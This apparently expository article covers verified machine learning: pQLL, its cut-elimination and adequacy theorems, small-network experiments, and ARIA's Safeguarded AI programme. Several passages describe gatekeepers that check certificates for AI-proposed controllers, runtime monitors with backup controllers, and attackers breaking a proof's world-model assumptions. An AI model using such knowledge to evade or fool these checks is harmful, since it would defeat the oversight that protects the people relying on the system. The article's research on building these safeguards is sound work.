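The paper's central result about proofs is cut-elimination. A mechanical procedure turns any proof that uses cuts into one without them, and never lowers its value. The provability |Γ ⊢ Δ|, where Γ and Δ are lists of formulas, is therefore the same with or without the cut rule. A proof without cuts contains only pieces of the statement it proves, so a computer can find the best proof by checking finitely many candidates. Cut-elimination also implies that "false" has provability 0, so the logic is consistent. The paper uses p-sums largely because the cut rule involves multiplication,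 and the argument for cut-elimination needs an "or" over which multiplication distributes. Janis Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised the logic, including cut-elimination, in Rocq.

A second theorem covers the limit:

|Γ ⊢ Δ| in pQLL → |Γ ⊢ Δ| in ∞QLL, as p → ∞

∞QLL is the version that uses the ordinary minimum and maximum. In this version, a statement has provability of at least 1 exactly when it is provable in standard linear logic with a minor extra rule. So p measures how far the smooth logic is from a conventional one.

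### The adequacy theorem

Losses in machine learning normally add up, while the truth values of pQLL multiply. Taking the negative logarithm of each truth value converts one into the other. Lower numbers are now truer, a ≤ b simply costs a − b, and the additive "and" of losses a and b becomes

(1/p) × log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

This operation, log-sum-exp, is already common in machine learning. Capucci and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, so that the specification loss is the same kind of quantity as the ordinary one. For the car, the two logics give these losses:

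| Value of b (limit 1.25) | DL2 | pQLL, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.55 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Training with DL2 stops as soon as b is inside the limit, whereas training with pQLL keeps pushing b towards the middle, which leaves a margin for inputs the search did not try.

The adequacy theorem (Theorem 6.4) gives every value in the last column a logical meaning. Let f be the network, x an input near the data point x̂, ŷ the correct label and φ the specification. Let ⟦φ⟧ₚ be the loss, and let T be a set of axioms that record the label and the network's outputs at x. Then

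(x̂, ŷ, x, f ⊨ᵖ φ) = e^(−⟦φ⟧ₚ) = |⊢ φ| in T

The left side is the degree to which the network satisfies φ at x. The first equation is a definition, and the second is the substantive claim that the rules of the logic prove φ from the network's outputs to exactly the degree given by the loss. A loss of 0.92 corresponds to a provability of 0.4, and reducing the loss to 0.5 raises the provability to 0.61. The proof needs one rule beyond those of pQLL, and Capucci and colleagues describe that rule's logical status as their most pressing puzzle.

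A soft loss can still give the wrong yes-or-no answer. At b = 1.2 the car is within its limit, but the loss is slightly positive. The soft "or" can make the opposite error. If two alternatives each fail by 0.3, their combined loss at p = 1 is −0.39, although neither holds. The remedy is to train with a finite p and test with p = ∞. Flinkow and colleagues prove that at p = ∞ the loss is 0 or less exactly when the specification is true.

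The theorem applies only to propositional specifications, which cannot express "for all" over an infinite range. They can express a claim about all ten classes of an image network, because it is a finite list of claims joined by "and", but they cannot express robustness, which is a claim about every image within ε of a given one. The theorem describes the loss at one input at a time, and the search for bad inputs remains outside the logic.

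### Experiments on small networks

Thomas Flinkow, Capucci, Komendantskaya and Rosemary Monahan compared pQLL with DL2, STL, the four fuzzy logics and training on data alone. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and 340 photographs of dice that each show three faces. They kept the networks small because verification scales badly, and trained each one from five random starting points with the same settings for every logic. For a sample of test images, they then used Vehicle and Marabou to try to prove, within 30 seconds per case, that the specification held for every image within ε of the original.

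The table gives the average percentage of cases proved, with the network's ordinary accuracy in brackets. STL has a softness setting like p, and both are 5 here.

| Specification | Data only | DL2 | STL | pQLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit keeps its label | 0 (97.6) | 10.4 (97.1) | 0 (97.7) | 46.0 (96.1) |
| Correct digit's score stays above a threshold | 2.0 (97.6) | 24.2 (97.6) | 93.4 (97.5) | 93.4 (97.5) |
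| No confusion between clothing and footwear | 19.0 (87.4) | 31.0 (86.9) | 25.8 (87.2) | 87.2 (85.2) |
| Never two opposite faces of a die | 12.4 (83.8) | 13.5 (83.7) | 73.5 (83.8) | 69.7 (82.9) |
| Exactly one of each opposite pair | 6.2 (83.8) | 3.2 (83.7) | 10.6 (82.9) | 14.7 (82.5) |

pQLL did clearly better on digit labels and on clothing. When Flinkow and colleagues repeated the label test on pictures of clothing, they could prove 23.2% of cases with pQLL and none with DL2 or STL. They write that pQLL did substantially better on every constraint, which overstates these results. The threshold specification is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", so STL and pQLL treat it identically and tie. On opposite faces, STL is slightly ahead at this setting, and each logic reaches about 82 or 83% at its best setting.

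Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for digit labels and 2.2 for clothing and footwear. Setting p to 1 raised the proved share for clothing and footwear to 97.4% but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points on the 46% for digit labels. The verifier ran out of time on another 30% of the digit-label cases.

The experiments also show that a search for violations can make a network look much more reliable than it is. For the clothing and footwear networks trained with DL2, a search guided by DL2's own loss found no violation near 99.8% of images. A search guided by pQLL's loss found no violation near 61.8% of images, and Marabou could prove the property for only 31.0%. DL2's loss is flat wherever the network satisfies the property, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow.

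Flinkow and colleagues cannot fully explain why pQLL does better. It differs from the other logics in its range of values, its gradients and its closeness to the minimum and maximum, and the experiments do not separate these effects. They have also not proved any bound that would guarantee that a network with a low enough loss will pass verification. They describe the experiments as purely demonstrative.

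### "For all" as an average

Extending the adequacy theorem to robustness would require a smooth version of "for all". Capucci (2025) proposes averages in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*. "There exists" becomes the ordinary mean of the truth values, and "for all" becomes the harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly. For the values 2 and 0.5, the ordinary mean is 1.25 and the harmonic mean is 0.8. Both belong to a family of means with a parameter p, and as p grows they approach the maximum and the minimum, respectively. For infinitely many inputs, integrals replace the sums.

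An average can be high even when some inputs violate a safety property. Suppose the truth value is 2 for 99% of inputs and 0.5 for the rest. The harmonic mean is 1/(0.99/2 + 0.01/0.5) = 1.94, well above 1, although one input in a hundred violates the property. A larger p gives more weight to the worst cases, but at any finite p a rare enough violation can still leave the average above 1.

The theory is also incomplete. Capucci had no proof system for these quantifiers, and two attempts to fit them into the standard account of quantifiers in category theory failed because they required idempotence, which the soft connectives lack. Capucci and colleagues now plan a version of pQLL in which every variable has its own softness. The training objective already mixes two degrees of softness, taking an average over the data (p = 1) and the worst case around each data point (p = ∞).

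## The case for verified machine learning as a route to safety

Proving facts about a neural network is slow, specialised work, which Atkey and his co-authors justify on three premises. Networks are becoming parts of safety-critical software and should meet the same standards as the rest of it. Engineers should write each requirement once, in terms that an expert on the application can check. Proofs about the parts should combine into a proof about the whole. This is an argument about engineering standards, and neither the 2025 Vehicle paper nor the introduction to the 2026 paper on losses discusses catastrophic AI risk or regulation.

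### Networks as parts of safety-critical software

Capucci and colleagues write that networks are now used in controllers and other safety-critical systems, and so "inherit the specification and verification obligations" of conventional code. Newcomb and Ochoa's review of research from 2020 to mid-2025, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, starts from the view that testing, the usual alternative to proof, cannot by itself fully capture how modern models behave. Daggitt and colleagues say that networks need more help than ordinary code, which is usually close to correct by the time anyone tries to verify it.

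The obvious objection is that the case for verifying small controllers does not yet extend to large language models. The best verifiers can handle some networks with millions of neurons, but large networks have billions of parameters. The network in the vancomycin device has about 9,000.

Daggitt and colleagues answer that one of the main challenges is to design systems whose safety-critical properties are verifiable, while leaving the neural parts free to serve other goals. The car in the crosswind shows how this could work. When both readings are 2 metres, the car is safe if the controller's output is between −3.25 and −0.75. If a huge, unverifiable network outputs 0, a few lines of ordinary code could replace that with −0.8. The proof that the car stays on the road would still hold, because the system lemma covers every controller that meets the condition, including a bad network whose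 output is corrected by other code.

This answer also weakens the case for verifying networks. Similar code could cap the vancomycin dose, so neither of Vehicle's main examples strictly needs a proof about the network. A proof matters more for properties that nobody can enforce one output at a time, such as robustness, which compares the network's outputs on different inputs.

As another way around the size problem, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems should export what they know into ordinary code and prove that code correct. This depends on a conjecture that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. The conjecture is more plausible for a scheduling rule than for the ability to recognise a pedestrian.

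### Requirements that an expert can check

A single specification in everyday units lets experts check the requirement. It also prevents mismatches between what training optimises and what verification checks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how researchers had found such mismatches even for a property as simple as robustness.

If the single specification contains a mistake, the engineer trains the network on the wrong requirement, the verifier confirms that the network meets it, and the theorem prover accepts the result. With three separately written versions, differences between them might have revealed the mistake. The approach therefore relies on people reading the specification carefully, which is easier than reading thousands of lines of solver input.

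For many tasks there is nothing suitable to write. Daggitt and colleagues concede that Vehicle is not easily applicable to language and computer vision, which lack clear criteria for correctness. Cordeiro and colleagues sort the available properties into three groups, and their classification helps to explain why:

- Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean, like the rules for the aircraft adviser.
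- Geometric properties, such as robustness near a known image, depend only on distances between inputs.
- Hyper-properties, such as robustness everywhere, must hold for every input and not only for those near the data.

Image networks have few domain-specific properties. A geometric property is easy to state, but engineers also have to decide which images it should cover. Ideally it would cover every image the network will receive in use, but nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Engineers usually use small regions around the training images instead. A proof for those regions does not apply to a new photograph outside them.

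Daggitt and colleagues regard Vehicle as complementary to methods that give statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors. A vision network could estimate the car's position while a verified controller steers. But this would weaken the final theorem, because the proof assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. A vision network that exceeded that limit once in 10,000 readings, at ten readings a second, would exceed it 3.6 times an hour on average. The car may well stay on the road each time, but the proof would no longer guarantee it.

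Some researchers are more optimistic about language models. In *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, the speaker disputed the view that formal methods are too rigid for these models. The speaker promised certificates for properties such as secure code generation and catastrophic risks in conversation, with better guarantees than benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). This is a lower standard than a proof about every possible input, but it may be more realistic for language.

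### From proofs about parts to a proof about the whole

Combining separate proofs saves work when one part changes. If an engineer retrains the car's network, Marabou has to check the new version, but the Agda proof about the road stays the same. Conventional verification projects suggest the saving could be large. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature required about a person-year of re-verification.

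Donaldson also quotes members of the seL4 team, who found that the interfaces between parts of a proof are rarely small or stable. The interface in the car example is a single inequality. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, and note that a real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and reach its destination. They have shown that the parts can be combined, but not how large the interface would be in a realistic system.

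The combined theorem's guarantee also depends on how accurately it models the world. The car's proof assumes that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per step. A shift of 1.5 could put the car 3.5 metres from the centre, half a metre off the road, even though every proof would still be valid. An attacker could look for such assumptions and break them, for instance by interfering with the sensor.

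One remedy is a more realistic model, with continuous motion and probabilities, which is one reason to connect Vehicle to theorem provers with better mathematical libraries. Another is to check the assumptions while the system runs. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verified AI, describes in the programme's May 2026 thesis a monitor that checks whether observations still fit the model, and a simpler backup controller that can take over if they don't (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). This helps only if the backup has enough time and room to act. The car's proof leaves no spare margin, so detecting the gust one step later would be too late.

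Some evidence suggests that proofs about models can hold up in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers. One of the test systems was a manned helicopter. However, these components were ordinary software and contained no neural networks.

### Five problems for programming-language researchers

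In their 2025 position paper, Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages around them. The eleven authors include Daggitt and Komendantskaya but not Atkey. A few months later, Atkey co-wrote the Vehicle paper, which takes up the problems listed in the position paper.

The list has five items: the embedding gap, the lack of precise meaning in specification languages, proof certificates, the implementation gap, and support for property-driven training. The implementation gap is the difference between the network that people run and the translated copy that the verifier analyses. Rounding is one cause. Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either verifying the program that runs or proving that guarantees about the copy also hold for that program.

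They complained that VNN-LIB not only lacked a semantics but could refer to only one network at a time, so an engineer who compressed a large network into a smaller one could not use it to check whether the two gave similar outputs. It also could not refer to a data set, although a robustness specification may need to cover thousands of images.

They compare two languages that address these faults. CAISAR, from the French atomic energy commission, can use many verifiers and make them work together, but it lacks dependent types and so cannot include an input's size in the input's type. Vehicle can, and it can also pass results to a theorem prover, but it connects to far fewer verifiers. Daggitt and colleagues hope Vehicle will help solve most of the five problems. It has helped most with the embedding gap, while the implementation gap remains open.

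Komendantskaya alone wrote the companion argument, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Its long-term goal is one programming environment for the ordinary code, the network and all the proofs that connect them, because code and proof tend to drift apart when programmers write them in different languages. The idea of keeping code and proof together comes from proof-carrying code, a term George Necula coined almost three decades earlier.

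Komendantskaya's example is a car that follows another. If the rear car is closing the gap at speed v and brakes with deceleration B, it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop closing. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The cars cannot collide if the gap starts out larger than this and the network always brakes at least that hard. The required property is therefore

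gap > v²/(2B) ⇒ network's acceleration ≤ −B

This is another toy specification, because it requires the car to brake even when the other car is a kilometre ahead. The v² term makes it non-linear, so Marabou could not check it in this form. The example mainly illustrates the intended structure of the proof.

The environment would need connections to many provers, a sound way to turn specifications into training objectives, and certificates for the verifiers' results. Certificates avoid the need to prove a whole verifier correct, which would be nearly infeasible. For example, to show that the neuron f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) never outputs more than 1 when x ≤ 1, a verifier must rule out the case 2x − 1 > 1, which means 2x > 2. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x ≤ 2, a contradiction. The certificate for this case is the multiplier, 2, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

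The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. For a whole network, the certificate is a tree with a branch for each case and multipliers at the end of each branch. As Komendantskaya recounts, Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, but wrote the checker in C++, so people still had to trust the checker. Desmartin and colleagues then built the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, writing it in Imandra with exact arithmetic and proving it correct.

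### Atkey's project in the Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, funds Atkey's recent work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David "davidad" Dalrymple launched the programme. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was more ambitious than anything in the Vehicle papers. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical domains under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper".

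A gatekeeper needs a model of the world, a specification, and a certificate that the AI's proposed controller satisfies the specification in that model. A simple program checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it. The structure resembles Vehicle's, in which a network and a surrounding program together satisfy a property. But the research programme's goals also include probabilistic guarantees, such as an upper bound on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

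Atkey and Komendantskaya lead "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", one of 22 projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects. The other team members listed are Radu Mardare of Heriot-Watt and Matteo Capucci. Together, the project teams were to define the languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates, and publish the result as a single dissertation-length document for other parts of the programme to build on.

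Atkey and Komendantskaya's project aims to connect specifications of machine-learning components with those of cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment. The team considers existing research fragmented and wants a single framework for training on data, formal verification and reasoning with quantities. Capucci and colleagues report that the project's grant, MSAI-PR01-P05, funds Capucci, Atkey and Komendantskaya.

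The published result, pQLL, does not yet fulfil the project's title because it is still a propositional logic, not a predicate logic. Its truth values are also not probabilities, so a high degree of provability does not give the bound on harm that the programme aims for. The team would need a further theory to connect provability to that bound.

ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the project as active, while several others in the same strand have closed. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

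### How the programme changed direction

Late in 2025 ARIA announced it was dropping its plans for the machine-learning strand. It had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists this strand as cancelled. Ammann explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the money into the tools. General-purpose models would do the work intended for the specialised systems.

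ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann became director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

Ammann also gives a political reason in the new thesis. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann describes the goal as closing the gap between how fast AI agents write software and how fast anyone can verify it. None of this is evidence of Atkey's views on AI policy.

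The immediate effect on the theory projects was small. ARIA said that contracts, funding and objectives in the tooling strand would not change, and the new plan gives that strand more money. But the first large applications are now mostly ordinary software and hardware, which need no theory of how to train a neural controller. The cancelled round for cyber-physical applications would have been a more natural place to try such a theory. Ammann still lists medical devices, robots and energy grids as later targets, but the programme has only about a year left.

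Ammann also treats neural networks as a fairly easy part of the theory. Including them in a world model is "less a semantic challenge than a practical one", because a network is a continuous function. This need not contradict Capucci and colleagues' view that verified machine learning requires a new kind of logic, since pQLL addresses whether the losses used to train a network are adequate, rather than how to describe the trained network.

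### Criticism and prospects

Some critics object to gatekeepers on mathematical grounds. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026) states its conclusion in its title. A standard argument for such results starts from Alan Turing's halting problem. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so a rulebook that certified every safe program, and no unsafe ones, would identify every program that never finishes. Together with running P to see whether it stops, this would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

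The theorem matters less if a gatekeeper may reject some safe programs. Donaldson describes verification methods that already do this, by simplifying a program in a way that never hides an error but sometimes raises a false alarm. An engineer needs only one useful controller to pass. The argument from the theorem also does not apply to a single ReLU network with a fixed range of inputs and a linear property, because a verifier has only finitely many cases to check.

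NIST (2026), the American standards agency, presents a related proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences. This approach is compatible with verification, since checking the wind would also be useful when relying on a proof about the car.

The effort required for verification used to be a stronger objection than impossibility, but AI has changed this. Donaldson spent about twelve years on formal methods before turning to randomised testing because formal methods would not scale, but now thinks they "might finally have their day". Language models are good at writing proofs, and a proof checker can reject their mistakes. With AI's help, Donaldson completed a sizeable proof in the theorem prover Lean without having used it before. Such help removes much of the labour of proving the system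 lemma. It helps less with the network lemma, where the difficulty is the number of cases, and it doesn't settle what the specification should be.

Donaldson's new project, Keystone, applies these methods to the software that runs language models. ARIA funds it, and the partners are Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. This software has a definite job, so it is far easier to specify than a good answer to a question. The guarantee is also narrower, because correct software can still run a model that gives dangerous advice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that verification will secure substantial portions of vulnerable components but not eliminate all risks.
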